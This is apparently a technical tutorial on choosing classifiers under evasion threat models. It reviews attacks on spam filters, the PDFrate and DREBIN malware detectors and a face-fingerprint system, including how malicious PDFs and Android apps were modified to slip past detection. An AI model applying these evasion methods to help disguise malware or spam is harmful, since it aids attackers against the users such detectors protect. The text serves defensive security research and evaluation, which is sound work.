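# Choosing classifiers and hyperparameters under adversarial evasion threat models

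## Evasion attacks and why ordinary validation can choose the wrong model

An evasion attack changes an input so that an already trained classifier mislabels it. Spammers add harmless words to an advertisement until a filter lets it through. Malware authors pad a malicious PDF file with innocuous objects, and researchers have changed an image classifier's output by altering photographs too slightly for a person to notice. The standard way to choose a learning algorithm and its settings is to hold back some labelled data and keep the candidate that does best on it. This works well when nobody is trying to defeat the classifier, but under attack the chosen candidate can be worse than the alternatives, sometimes much worse.

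### Scores, errors and model selection

A typical detector turns each input into a list of numbers called features, such as how often each keyword occurs in a PDF file, which words appear in an email, or how bright each pixel is. It computes a score $g(x)$ from the features $x$ and flags the input as malicious when the score reaches a threshold. A false positive is a legitimate input that the detector flags, and a false negative is a malicious one that it passes. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so a fair comparison usually holds one rate fixed and compares the other. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) compared PDF malware detectors by the share of malware each one missed when it flagged 0.5% of legitimate files.

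Even a tiny false positive rate can produce many false alarms, because normal events vastly outnumber attacks in most security work (Cárdenas and Baras, 2006, *Evaluation of Classifiers*). If one event in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that catches every attack and wrongly flags 0.1% of normal events raises about ten false alarms for each real attack.

Training fits the detector's parameters, such as the weight on each word. Hyperparameters are settings that the designer fixes beforehand. A support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with the widest margin it can, has a constant $C$ that sets how heavily training errors count. The common RBF kernel, which allows a curved boundary, adds a second hyperparameter, $\gamma$, that sets how far each training example's influence reaches. Model selection means choosing the algorithm, the features and the hyperparameters. Most designers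 do it by cross-validation. They split the data into $k$ parts, train each candidate on all parts but one, test it on the part left out, and repeat until every part has served as the test. They then choose the candidate with the lowest average error.

### Data that react to the classifier

For a candidate with settings $h$, cross-validation estimates the expected loss

$$R(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[\ell(f_h(x),y)\big],$$

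where $f_h$ is the trained classifier, $y$ the true label, $\ell$ the cost of an error and $p$ the distribution that produced the collected data. The estimate is useful only if future inputs also come from $p$. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, call this the stationarity assumption.

An attacker breaks it in a particular way. Write $A_h(x)$ for the input that the attacker submits in place of $x$ when facing candidate $h$. The quantity that the designer now cares about is

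$$R_{\text{att}}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[\ell(f_h(A_h(x)),y)\big].$$

Selection is difficult because $A$ depends on the classifier, as its subscript indicates. Each candidate would face different future inputs, so no fixed test set can represent them all. For example, a collection of last year's evasive spam measures resistance to attacks on last year's filter. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) observed in *Adversarial Classification* that the usual methods for data that drift over time do not solve the problem either, because they let the data change but do not let the change depend on the classifier.

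Dalvi and colleagues tested naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier that was then the standard spam filter, on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. On unaltered mail, it missed 94 spam messages and wrongly flagged 2 legitimate ones, an accuracy of almost 97%. They then let a simulated spammer who knew the filter add as many as 20 words to each spam message, and the filter missed all 481. Its accuracy was still 83%, about what a filter that never flags anything would score on this mail. A version that accounted for the spammer missed only 93, but it was tested against the same spammer it was designed for.

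Ordinary validation can choose the wrong model because evasion attacks degrade some classifiers faster than others. If every candidate's performance fell by the same amount, the model that won ordinary validation would still be the right choice. Biggio, Fumera and Roli found that eight spam filters that performed almost equally in ordinary testing differed clearly under simulated attack.

Ordinary validation can also lead to a bad choice of threshold. Biggio, Fumera and Roli tested a system that checks both face and fingerprint, with its threshold set to accept one impostor in a thousand. It accepted about 10% of simulated impostors who had a perfect copy of the target's face, and about 70% of those who had a perfect copy of the fingerprint. These rates are a hundred or more times the intended one, and ordinary testing would not reveal the difference, though they concede that assuming perfect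 copies may be too pessimistic.

### Evasion is not poisoning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks partly by when they happen. In a poisoning attack, the adversary interferes with training, for example by adding examples to the training data, so that the resulting classifier is flawed. In an evasion attack, the adversary changes the inputs the classifier receives once it is in use, but not the classifier itself. Backdoor attacks need both kinds of access, because the adversary plants a pattern during training and adds the same pattern to later inputs.

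Poisoning can also mislead ordinary validation. Biggio, Fumera and Roli compared two values of $\gamma$ for a network intrusion detector, an SVM that learns only what normal traffic looks like. Without an attack, $\gamma=0.5$ performed slightly better than $\gamma=0.01$. Once about 1% of the training packets came from an attacker imitating the intrusions planned for later, $\gamma=0.5$ performed worse than $\gamma=0.01$, whose performance hardly changed until the attacker's share passed 30%. At large $\gamma$, the SVM puts a narrow peak around every training example, including the planted ones, and so learns to accept the intrusions. They picked the two values to illustrate the problem clearly, so the example shows that ordinary validation can choose the wrong model, but not how often it does.

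A designer can counter poisoning by cleaning the training data or by using learning methods that a few odd examples barely affect. Cleaning doesn't help against evasion, because the training data may already be sound.

### How large a change

A simulated attacker needs a limit, since one who may change anything can simply submit a legitimate file. The attack budget is that limit. For an attacker who can only probe the detector it may be a number of queries or attempts; otherwise it is usually a maximum distance $\varepsilon$ between the original input $x$ and the changed input $x+\delta$. Four measures of distance are common:

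- the number of features changed, also called L0;
- L1, the total change, $\sum_i|\delta_i|$;
- L2, the straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$;
- L-infinity, the largest change to any one feature, $\max_i|\delta_i|$.

Counting changed features suits spam, where each added or misspelled word is one change. L1 distance suits keyword counts in a PDF file, where it equals the number of keywords added. For images, Biggio and Roli (2017) explain in *Wild Patterns* that L2 and L-infinity limits usually produce a faint change across all pixels, whereas an L1 limit produces strong changes to a few, similar to salt-and-pepper noise. Some features are harder to change than others, so Lowd and Meek give each feature its own weight in the L1 sum in *Adversarial Learning*. Removing an object from a PDF file tends to corrupt it, so Biggio and colleagues allow their attacker only to add objects.

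The measure can decide which classifier looks safer. Take a linear score $g(x)=w\cdot x+b$ and an attacker who wants to push it down. With budget $\varepsilon$, the largest possible fall is $\varepsilon\max_i|w_i|$ under L1, $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$ under L2 and $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$ under L-infinity. Now compare a detector that puts all its weight on one feature with a detector that spreads it over four, both starting from the same score:

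| Budget of 1, measured in | Largest fall, weights (4, 0, 0, 0) | Largest fall, weights (2, 2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4 | 2 |
| L2 | 4 | 4 |
| L-infinity | 4 | 8 |

The detectors are the same in every row, but the spread-out one is safer under L1, equally safe under L2 and less safe under L-infinity. Biggio and colleagues encountered the L1 case in their PDF experiments. The best attack against a linear SVM was to keep adding the one keyword whose weight helped the attacker most, usually "/Linearized", and 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade it, whatever the value of $C$.

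Clean accuracy is the share of unmanipulated inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a given attack within a given budget. Robust accuracy means little unless the attack and budget are both stated, because a weak attack leaves most labels correct and makes any classifier look strong. Attackers only need to alter malicious files to evade a malware detector, so the equivalent measure is often the detection rate under attack at a fixed false positive rate.

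### FGSM, PGD and adversarial training

For a classifier with a smooth score or loss, the gradient tells the attacker which way to move each feature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced, takes a single step:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the training loss and $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters. If the loss were exactly linear near $x$, this would be the best attack under an L-infinity budget, because it moves every feature by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that in practice the attacker also has to clip the result to legal values, such as 0 to 255 for pixels. Although FGSM is crude, it made one neural network mislabel 89.4% of the attacked inputs, with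 an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

Real losses curve, so a direction that is good at $x$ may be poor a little further on. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x^{(t)},y)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any point outside the budget back to the nearest point inside it. The attack in the 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues already had this form, except that it lowered the score $g$ directly and scaled the gradient to unit length instead of taking signs. They pushed the score as low as the budget allowed because an input that only just crosses the threshold stops working as soon as the defender adjusts the threshold slightly.

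Adversarial training turns the attack into a training method. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) states it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}J(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximization is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. Each training step runs PGD on every example in a batch, computes the gradient of the loss at the resulting points, and uses it to update $\theta$. Danskin's theorem justifies this update for continuously differentiable functions, provided the attack has reached the inner maximum. PGD does not guarantee that, so training reliably lowers the loss only at the points PGD reaches. The method is also computationally intensive, since ten attack steps require ten extra gradient computations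 per example, and it adds the budget, step size and number of steps as hyperparameters.

For linear SVMs, the inner maximum has an exact solution. Biggio and Roli describe a result by Xu and colleagues that turns the min-max problem into ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the weights. The norm in the penalty depends on the distance measure used to limit the attacker's changes, so a designer who chooses a penalty for a linear SVM is also choosing which kind of attacker to defend against, even if unintentionally.

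### Where the idea came from

Much of the recent literature dates the field to 2014, when work on deep networks and barely altered images drew wide attention. Biggio and Roli date it to 2004, with the work of Dalvi and colleagues. The dates support them, although they have a stake as members of the University of Cagliari group that did much of the earlier work.

Dalvi and colleagues treated classification as a game in which each side weighs gains against losses. Each changed word counts as a loss to the spammer, who stops when the losses would exceed the value of getting through. Solving the full game was computationally infeasible, so they computed one good move for each player. When both sides kept moving, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. The words spammers added soon stopped looking innocent to the filter, so spammers dropped them, and a round later the words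 looked innocent again. In this 2004 model, the spammer knew everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek soon criticised that assumption as unrealistic and dropped it.

Cárdenas and Baras asked how to judge a detector, and answered: by the worst attack that is feasible. They repeat a joke that a standard collection of news articles "never tried to evade your classifier". In their formulation the defender picks a strategy $s$ from those available, the attacker then picks the most damaging feasible attack $a$, and the figure of merit is

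$$r^*=\min_{s}\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}[L],$$

the lowest expected cost that the defender can guarantee. One of their examples has an intrusion detector that raises an alarm on half of normal events and three quarters of attacks, and an attacker who controls only how common attacks are. An operator who always trusts the alarm can be wrong 50% of the time, and one who always ignores it can be wrong every time. An operator who ignores it at random one time in five is wrong exactly 40% of the time, whatever the attacker does, and no other policy has a better worst case.

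The Cagliari group then brought the attacker into model selection. The 2013 paper proposed using its gradient attack to choose models and set parameters. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, a 2018 survey, credits that paper with the first demonstration that optimisation-based attacks defeat learning algorithms. Biggio, Fumera and Roli generalised the procedure in 2014. The designer splits the data as usual, replaces some samples with simulated attack samples, and measures each candidate at increasing attack budgets. A budget of zero is ordinary validation, so the only drawback of adding the other budgets is the considerable effort of simulating the attacks. Biggio, Fumera and Roli give only general guidelines for the simulation, so the designer has to work out what the attacker wants, knows and can do in each application.

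## Writing down what the attacker wants, knows and can do

Before simulating an attack, the designer has to decide which attacker to simulate. A written description of that attacker is called a threat model. Biggio, Fumera and Roli describe the attacker by its goal, knowledge and capabilities, and assume that it acts rationally. Once the designer has specified all three, the attack is the solution to an optimisation problem, so the designer doesn't have to guess which tricks the attacker will try.

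### Goal

The attacker's goal includes the kind of harm they want to cause and how selective they are. In an integrity violation, something malicious gets past the classifier. In an availability violation, legitimate users lose access because the classifier wrongly blocks them. In a privacy violation, the attacker extracts confidential information from the system. A spammer's attack is indiscriminate if getting any message through is enough, and targeted if a particular message has to get through.

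The designer then expresses the goal as a quantity that the attacker maximises or minimises, such as the share of spam that the filter passes. This quantity also determines what to measure when comparing candidates. If the attacker wants the filter to block legitimate mail, the attack shows up as false positives, which a detection rate does not measure.

### Knowledge

The model has five entries for knowledge:

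- the training data;
- the features;
- the learning algorithm and the kind of decision function, such as a linear SVM;
- the trained parameters, such as the weight on each word and the threshold;
- feedback, such as the labels that the classifier returns for inputs the attacker submits.

Some entries make others redundant. In their spam example, Biggio, Fumera and Roli give the attacker the features, the decision function and its weights, and leave the training data and feedback blank because this attacker would learn nothing more from either. An attacker who has the training data, the features and the algorithm can usually train a close copy of the classifier, so keeping only the parameters secret gives little protection.

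They advise designers to assume they can keep very little secret. Security engineers generally agree, because a defence that depends on a secret fails all at once if the secret leaks. But an attacker who knows everything may be rarer than one who knows a little, so it is worth filling in the knowledge entries more than once, for attackers of different strength.

### Capability, and the attack that follows

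To describe the attacker's capability, the designer states whether the attacker can influence the training data or only later inputs, whether the attack changes how common each class is, which samples of each class the attacker controls, and which features the attacker can change and by how much. For evasion, the early items are usually easy to specify because the attacker leaves the training data alone and alters only malicious samples. Most of the work is in specifying the possible feature changes, because features often depend on each other and the altered object must still serve its purpose.

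The spam example shows how the attack follows. Each feature $x_i$ is 1 if word $i$ occurs in the message and 0 if it does not, and a linear filter gives the word a weight $w_i$, positive if it suggests spam. The attacker may change at most $n_{\max}$ words, and so solves

$$\min_{x'}\;\sum_i w_i x'_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i|x'_i-x_i|\le n_{\max}.$$

The attacker can find the solution without a search. The attacker goes through the words from the largest $|w_i|$ to the smallest, inserts each missing word that has a negative weight, misspells each word present that has a positive weight, and stops after $n_{\max}$ changes. An attacker who did not know the weights could not order the words this way, so changing just this one assumption in the threat model would require a different attack.

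### A PDF malware detector as a template

PDFrate was an online service that scored PDF files for malware. Its designers, Smutz and Stavrou, had published much of how it worked. In 2014, Šrndić and Laskov, in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, collected what an outsider could learn about it and then attacked it. Their facts fill in the model as follows:

| Entry | PDFrate |
|---|---|
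| Goal | Get malicious files past the detector (integrity violation, indiscriminate) |
| Training data | Public: about 5,000 benign and 5,000 malicious files |
| Features | 202 in total, 135 of them published |
| Learning algorithm | Published: a random forest, which takes a vote among 1,000 decision trees |
| Trained parameters | Secret, though an attacker can train an approximate copy |
| Feedback | A score from 0 to 100% for any file that a user uploads |
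| Influence on training data | None |
| Effect on how common malware is | None |
| Samples the attacker controls | Every malicious file, no benign ones |
| Features the attacker can change | 35 up or down, 33 only upwards, the other 134 only indirectly |
| Limit on changes | The file must still open, and the malicious code must still work |

The score listed in the feedback entry shows an attacker whether each change helps. A verdict of "malicious" or "benign" would have been enough for users.

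The entry on changeable features relies on a difference in how PDFrate and ordinary PDF readers read a file. A PDF reader starts at the end of the file, finds the address of an index, and jumps to it. PDFrate scanned the raw bytes from beginning to end. Šrndić and Laskov inserted text between the index and the end of the file, so PDFrate counted it but PDF readers skipped it. They confirmed with a separate malware analysis service that the malicious files still worked.

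Even so, they could not set all 68 directly changeable features independently, because many of the features depend on each other. In one file, their algorithm set a target of zero for the length of the author name, but the name came out 11 characters long because the algorithm had also set targets for the numbers of letters and digits in it. It also set a negative target for the file size. They applied each change separately, skipped the impossible ones, and hoped the resulting file would be close enough.

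### How much the missing knowledge protected PDFrate

Šrndić and Laskov named their scenarios by what the attacker knew well: F for the features, T for the training data and C for the classifier. They tested F, FT, FC and FTC. Attackers without the training data collected other PDF files, and attackers without the classifier trained an SVM as a surrogate, or stand-in, for the target. All the attackers worked offline and sent PDFrate only the finished file.

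The attacks used 100 malicious files already in PDFrate's training data, which should have made evasion harder. Before the attacks, 97 of the files scored 100%. The attacker who knew only the features lowered the median score to about 33% with the better of two attacks, and the attacker with full knowledge lowered it to 28%, a surprisingly small difference. PDFrate had no official threshold, but at 50%, at least three quarters of the files would have passed in every case except when the least informed attacker used the weaker attack.

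Having the training data made the attacker's forecasts more accurate. An attacker who knew the algorithm but had to collect other data expected a median score of about 18% and got 37%. With the real training data, the forecast was 29% and the result 28%. Accurate forecasts matter to an attacker who has only one attempt and needs to know beforehand whether the file will pass.

Šrndić and Laskov conclude that knowledge of the features did most to make PDFrate insecure. Their experiments only partly support this. An attacker who knew roughly two thirds of the features, and could directly change about one third, succeeded. But the attacker had that knowledge in all four scenarios, so the experiments include no comparison with an attacker who lacked it. They left that case for later work because they knew of no technique for it.

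Šrndić and Laskov also tested a defence that Smutz and Stavrou had designed against an attacker who replaces the values of the most informative features with random values typical of benign files. The defence alters some of the malicious training files in the same way, so that the classifier learns to recognise files altered like this. It worked well against that attack, but when they tried one that copies the features of a particular benign file, accuracy on the attacked files fell below 10%. When they put examples of the new attack into the training data instead, the classifier resisted it.

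The defence therefore protected against the attack in the threat model but hardly at all against another attack on the same features. A designer who trains and evaluates a classifier with the same simulated attack would never discover this weakness. The threat model should set limits on what the attacker can do, and the designer should try several attacks within those limits.

### FAIL and the NIST taxonomy

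*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean et al., 2018) criticizes researchers for often restricting only one kind of attacker knowledge, typically of the algorithm, and leaving the rest unstated. Security companies more often keep features secret. The paper's FAIL model has four dimensions: Features, Algorithms, Instances (the training examples) and Leverage (the features the attacker can change). Each comes with questions for the designer. For features, the designer asks which ones could stay secret and whether the attacker could read their exact values. For leverage, the designer asks which features the attacker can modify and what side effects the modifications have.

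Most of this overlaps with the 2014 model, which already included the features an attacker can change as part of capability. FAIL has no separate entry for feedback and treats the number of queries as part of the attacker's budget. Its main advantage is that it gives leverage the same status as knowledge and encourages the designer to vary one dimension at a time.

Suciu and colleagues did this with an existing attack on a neural network that reads handwritten digits, making 100 attempts in each setting. Here are most of their results:

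| Restriction on the attacker | Success on the attacker's own model | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 32% of the features hidden | 67% | 3% |
| 62% of the features hidden | 86% | 7% |
| Surrogate has one hidden layer fewer | 99% | 10% |
| Surrogate has narrower layers | 82% | 20% |
| 30% of the training images missing | 93% | 18% |
| Can change only 18% of the image | 80% | 4% |
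| Can change only 41% of the image | 80% | 34% |
| Can change only 62% of the image | 80% | 80% |

The drop in attack success from 80% to 3% or 7% exaggerates the effect of hiding features, which Suciu and colleagues emphasise. The unrestricted attacker works on the target itself, while attackers who can't see some features have to work on a surrogate. Losing 30% of the training images also forces the attacker to use a surrogate, and that alone cuts success to 18%. A fairer estimate is that hiding features reduced success from about 18% to about 5%. With only 100 attempts per setting, the difference between 3% and 7% may be chance.

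Secrecy seems to have helped here much more than it helped PDFrate, which kept a third of its features secret and still failed. The difference may be partly due to the attacks. The digit attack changes as few pixels as it can, so a small mismatch between surrogate and target can make it fail, whereas one of the attacks on PDFrate pushed files far past the surrogate's boundary. If that is part of the reason, secrecy that stops an attack making minimal changes may not stop one that goes well past the boundary, and designers should be careful about generalising from either study.

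The leverage results are easier to interpret because those attackers all had the target model. Attackers who could change 62% of the image did as well as those who could change all of it, but those who could change only 18% nearly always failed. A designer may gain more by choosing features from sources the attacker does not control than by trying to keep the features secret.

The current taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a wider scope, covering the type of machine learning method and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge as well as the timing of an attack. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* lists the goals as availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise, the same three as in 2014. The taxonomy is useful for naming an attack in terms others will recognise,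 but a designer who wants to simulate the attack still has to decide which features it changes and by how much.

### Real objects instead of feature vectors

So far, the attacker's limits have mostly been limits on features. But attackers submit files, messages and apps, and a list of feature values may not correspond to any working object. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, define the attack on the object itself. They ask the designer to write down four constraints:

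- **Available transformations:** the edits the attacker can make, for example adding code but not removing it.
- **Preserved semantics:** what must stay the same, with tests to check it, for example that the malware still contacts its server.
- **Plausibility:** what the object must look like to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** which ordinary clean-up steps the changes must survive, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

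The attack on PDFrate does well on the first two and badly on the last. Šrndić and Laskov admit that anyone who knows where to look could easily detect the inserted text. Stripping that text from every file before scoring it would defeat this version of the attack without changing the classifier, but Šrndić and Laskov believe an attacker could make the same changes less conspicuously.

Let $\varphi$ be the function that extracts features, $z$ the original object and $x=\varphi(z)$ its features. If the attacker wants to change the features by $\delta$ and applies a real transformation $T$, the result is

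$$\varphi(T(z))=x+\delta+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ stands for the side-effect features, the extra changes that come with keeping the object valid. For example, adding a function call to a program may mean adding the code that prepares its inputs. The side effects can help or hurt the attacker, and in software it is usually impossible to calculate them in advance. The unwanted 11-character author name is an example from PDFrate.

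Testing an attack only on feature values, without building real objects, can make it look too strong. Smutz and Stavrou's hypothetical attack did severe damage when Šrndić and Laskov applied it directly to feature values, but it barely worked when they built actual PDF files. They could change only five of the ten features they targeted, and the side effects of those changes undid much of the attack's remaining effect.

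Measuring an attacker's effort by the number of features changed can also make a defence look too strong. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN, a linear SVM that detects Android malware, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Their attacker knew both classifiers fully, cut working pieces of code out of benign apps, and inserted them into malware behind conditions that were always false, so the new code never ran. Sec-SVM did force the attacker to add more features, but adding them took little effort. The attack succeeded against both classifiers on every app the tool managed to process, usually with less than 100 seconds of code insertion per app.

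A theorem in the same paper helps to reconcile these two errors. If the limits on changes to feature vectors allow everything the real attacker can do, a successful attack on real objects can exist only if one on feature vectors does too. So if a complete search of the feature vectors finds no attack, none exists on real objects either. If the search does find one, that attack may still be impossible in practice. The guarantee no longer holds if the designer adds a limit that real attackers do not have to respect, such as a maximum of 20 changed features when a script can add 100 just as easily.

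### Setting the budget

A sensible way to set the budget is therefore to list the edits an attacker could make, apply them in increasing amounts, and check after each increase whether the object still works. For malware, this means running the file in an isolated environment. Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started each modified app on an emulator, which they describe as a smoke test, since it could not explore everything an app does.

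When the need to preserve function doesn't clearly limit the attacker's changes, the designer can use ordinary data to set a limit. Šrndić and Laskov ruled out any change that would take a feature outside the range they had seen in real PDF files. Pierazzi and colleagues noticed that their early attacks requested suspiciously many permissions, so they allowed each inserted piece of code to add at most one, and none that the Android documentation lists as dangerous. The designer should record these limits as judgements about what a defender would notice.

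For images, researchers usually limit the distance between the original and the altered image instead of requiring that function be preserved, because a small enough change to the pixels leaves a picture of a dog looking like a dog. This is convenient, but it can exclude changes that a person would accept, such as shifting the picture slightly to one side, which alters many pixels by a large amount.

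Free text is harder still, because deleting the word "not" can reverse a sentence, while a complete paraphrase can change almost every word and preserve the meaning. One text attack that Pierazzi and colleagues catalogue replaces letters with similar-looking characters or words with near-synonyms, keeps the number of edits small, and uses a study with human readers to check that the result is plausible. The designer can similarly define which rewrites count as successful, have people check a sample, and limit the attacker's effort instead of the distance.

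Effort can mean queries, time or attempts. Suciu and colleagues give the maximum number of queries to the target as an example of an evasion budget. A query limit is easier to justify for an online service that counts requests and can block an account than for antivirus software that the attacker can install and query freely. Time is a suitable measure for attacks that need a lot of computation or manual work. The Android experiment shows why it is worth measuring, because a criminal business can easily spend minutes on each app.

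Queries and attempts are worth counting separately, because an attacker limited to one attempt at the target can still do a great deal of work elsewhere. In one of the PDFrate attacks, Šrndić and Laskov generated 30 versions of each file, tested them on a local model, and submitted only the best. PDFrate would have logged only one upload for each file.

The number of attempts can matter as much as the success rate of each one. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

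$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

If attempts are independent, an attack that works 3% of the time has a 78% chance of working at least once in 50 tries. Real attempts are rarely independent, since a file that fails for one reason often fails again for the same reason, so the true figure may be lower. But a designer who reports only the 3% assumes the attacker gets a single attempt. The system's owner can sometimes make that assumption roughly true, for example by locking an account after several failures.

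Whatever the unit, the budget should be a range, because nobody knows how far a real attacker will be willing to go.

### How one assumption set the biometric result

The face and fingerprint system from the 2014 paper shows how much can depend on a single line of the threat model. The system compares a visitor's face and fingerprint with the stored records of the person the visitor claims to be. Each comparison produces a score, and the system accepts the visitor if

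$$\frac{p(x_{\text{fing}}\mid\text{genuine})}{p(x_{\text{fing}}\mid\text{impostor})}\cdot\frac{p(x_{\text{face}}\mid\text{genuine})}{p(x_{\text{face}}\mid\text{impostor})}\ge t.$$

Biggio, Fumera and Roli considered a threshold $t$ at which the system accepts 90% of genuine users. Their attacker is weak in terms of knowledge, since it knows whom to impersonate and which traits the system uses, but not the decision rule or its parameters, and gets no feedback. The attacker can fake only one trait.

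Making and testing fake fingers and faces is laborious, so the experiments simulated the fakes by replacing the impostor's score for one trait with a genuine user's score. This assumes that the attacker can make a perfect fake every time, and the jump in false acceptance to about 10% or 70% depends on that assumption. Faking one trait can be enough because the formula multiplies two ratios. A perfect fake makes one ratio as large as it would be for the genuine user, and if that ratio is large enough, a poor score on the other trait cannot bring the product below $t$.

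A rough calculation shows how much depends on this possibly too pessimistic assumption. Suppose that only some fakes are perfect and that the rest work no better than having no fake at all:

| Share of fakes that are perfect | False acceptance, fake face | False acceptance, fake fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 7.1% |
| All | 10% | 70% |

The general warning still holds if only one fake in ten is perfect, because the system then accepts impostors at 11 or 71 times the intended rate. The comparison between the sensors is less reliable because it assumes that faces and fingerprints are equally easy to copy. If nearly every fake face worked but fewer than about one fake fingerprint in seven did, faking a face would be the easier attack, and a designer who relied on the original simulation would strengthen the wrong sensor.

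## Simulating attackers with full, partial and query-only knowledge

Once the threat model is written, the designer has to turn its knowledge entries into attacks that can actually run. Published evaluations usually run several, ordered by how much the attacker knows. For DREBIN, the linear Android malware detector, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, simulated five attackers:

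| Attacker | Knowledge | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-effort | None | Submits the malware unchanged |
| Obfuscation | None | Runs the malware through a commercial tool that scrambles code |
| Mimicry | The features, and a collection of similar apps | Makes the malware's features more like those of benign apps |
| Limited knowledge | Also the learning algorithm | Trains a surrogate and attacks that |
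| Full knowledge | Everything, including the trained weights | Attacks DREBIN's own weights |

Demontis and colleagues concede that an attacker is unlikely to learn the trained weights. They include the full-knowledge attacker as an upper bound on the damage and a reference for judging the others. With the threshold set to flag 1% of benign apps, that attacker cut DREBIN's detection rate to 60% by changing two features per app. The obfuscation tool rewrote far more of the code, yet the detection rate never fell below 90%. Large changes that aren't aimed at the classifier are therefore a poor substitute for a simulated attack.

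### Full knowledge: a constrained search

Biggio and colleagues write the full-knowledge attack as

$$\min_x\; g(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x^0)\le d_{\max},$$

where $x^0$ is the original malicious sample, $d$ a measure of distance and $d_{\max}$ the attack budget. The application can add constraints, such as $x_f\ge x^0_f$ for a keyword count $f$ that the attacker can only increase. Biggio and colleagues solve the problem with the form of PGD described earlier, taking steps of fixed length against the gradient of $g$ until the score stops falling.

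The designer needs a formula for the gradient. For a linear classifier it is just the weight vector $w$, the same everywhere. For an SVM with the RBF kernel it is

$$\nabla g(x)=-2\gamma\sum_i\alpha_i y_i\,e^{-\gamma\|x-x_i\|^2}(x-x_i),$$

where the $x_i$ are training examples, the $y_i$ their labels and the $\alpha_i$ coefficients from training. Each term fades with distance from its training example, and fades faster when $\gamma$ is large. So $\gamma$ affects the attack as well as the classifier: at a large value the search can stall because the gradient has almost vanished, even though an evading sample exists.

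Many features, such as keyword counts, are discrete, so an attacker can't change them by fractional amounts. Biggio and colleagues suggest looking at the permitted neighbours of the current point that lower the score and picking the one whose change aligns best with the gradient. If the classifier is linear and every feature is 0 or 1, the attacker can find the exact optimum without a search by changing features in order of weight, as in the spam example. The attack on DREBIN worked this way, except that it never removed features from an app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components, because removing them could break the app.

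### The mimicry term

Plain descent can fail in two ways. It can stop at a local minimum or on a flat stretch where the score is still above the threshold. It can also drift into a region with hardly any training data, where a surrogate's score says little about the target's. To deal with both, Biggio and colleagues add a term that pulls the search towards known legitimate samples:

$$\min_x\;\hat g(x)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i\,:\,y_i^c=-1}k\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x^0)\le d_{\max}.$$

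Here $\hat g$ is whichever score the attacker can compute, the target's own or a surrogate's. The sum runs over $n$ samples that the classifier labels legitimate. The kernel $k$ is largest when $x$ coincides with $x_i$ and decreases with distance at a rate set by $h$. The sum therefore estimates the density of legitimate samples near $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that estimate. Biggio and colleagues call this term the mimicry component.

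They demonstrated the attack on a linear SVM that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. With $\lambda=0$, the attack quickly turned a 3 into an image that the SVM labelled 7, although it looked little like one. With $\lambda=10$, the score fell more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits. Mimicry hindered the attack here because plain descent already takes the best route against a known linear classifier. Mimicry is more useful against neural networks, whose score can be so flat far from the boundary that plain descent makes no progress. It also made attacks on the nonlinear PDF detectors more successful.

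The density term shrinks in proportion to $1/(nh)$, so Biggio and colleagues recommend choosing $\lambda$ so that $\lambda/(nh)$ is at least comparable to the range of the score. In their PDF tests, $n$ was at most 50 and $h$ was 10, so they set $\lambda=500$. Candidates can have very different score ranges, so a designer who uses the same $\lambda$ for all of them may attack some much more effectively than others.

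### Limited knowledge: training a surrogate

An attacker who lacks the trained model can collect data from a similar source, train a surrogate, solve the same constrained problem with the surrogate's score $\hat g$, and submit the result to the target. Biggio and Roli distinguish attackers who know the target's learning algorithm from those who must guess it. They add that a surrogate can also help an attacker who knows the algorithm but finds it too hard to optimise against.

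To label the surrogate's training data, the attacker can use the true labels or, if the target gives feedback, submit each sample and record the target's output. With the target's outputs as labels, the surrogate also learns the target's mistakes, which the attacker wants to exploit. This relabelling made little difference in the 2013 PDF tests because the targets labelled nearly every sample correctly. It requires one query per sample, which the designer should count against the attacker's query budget.

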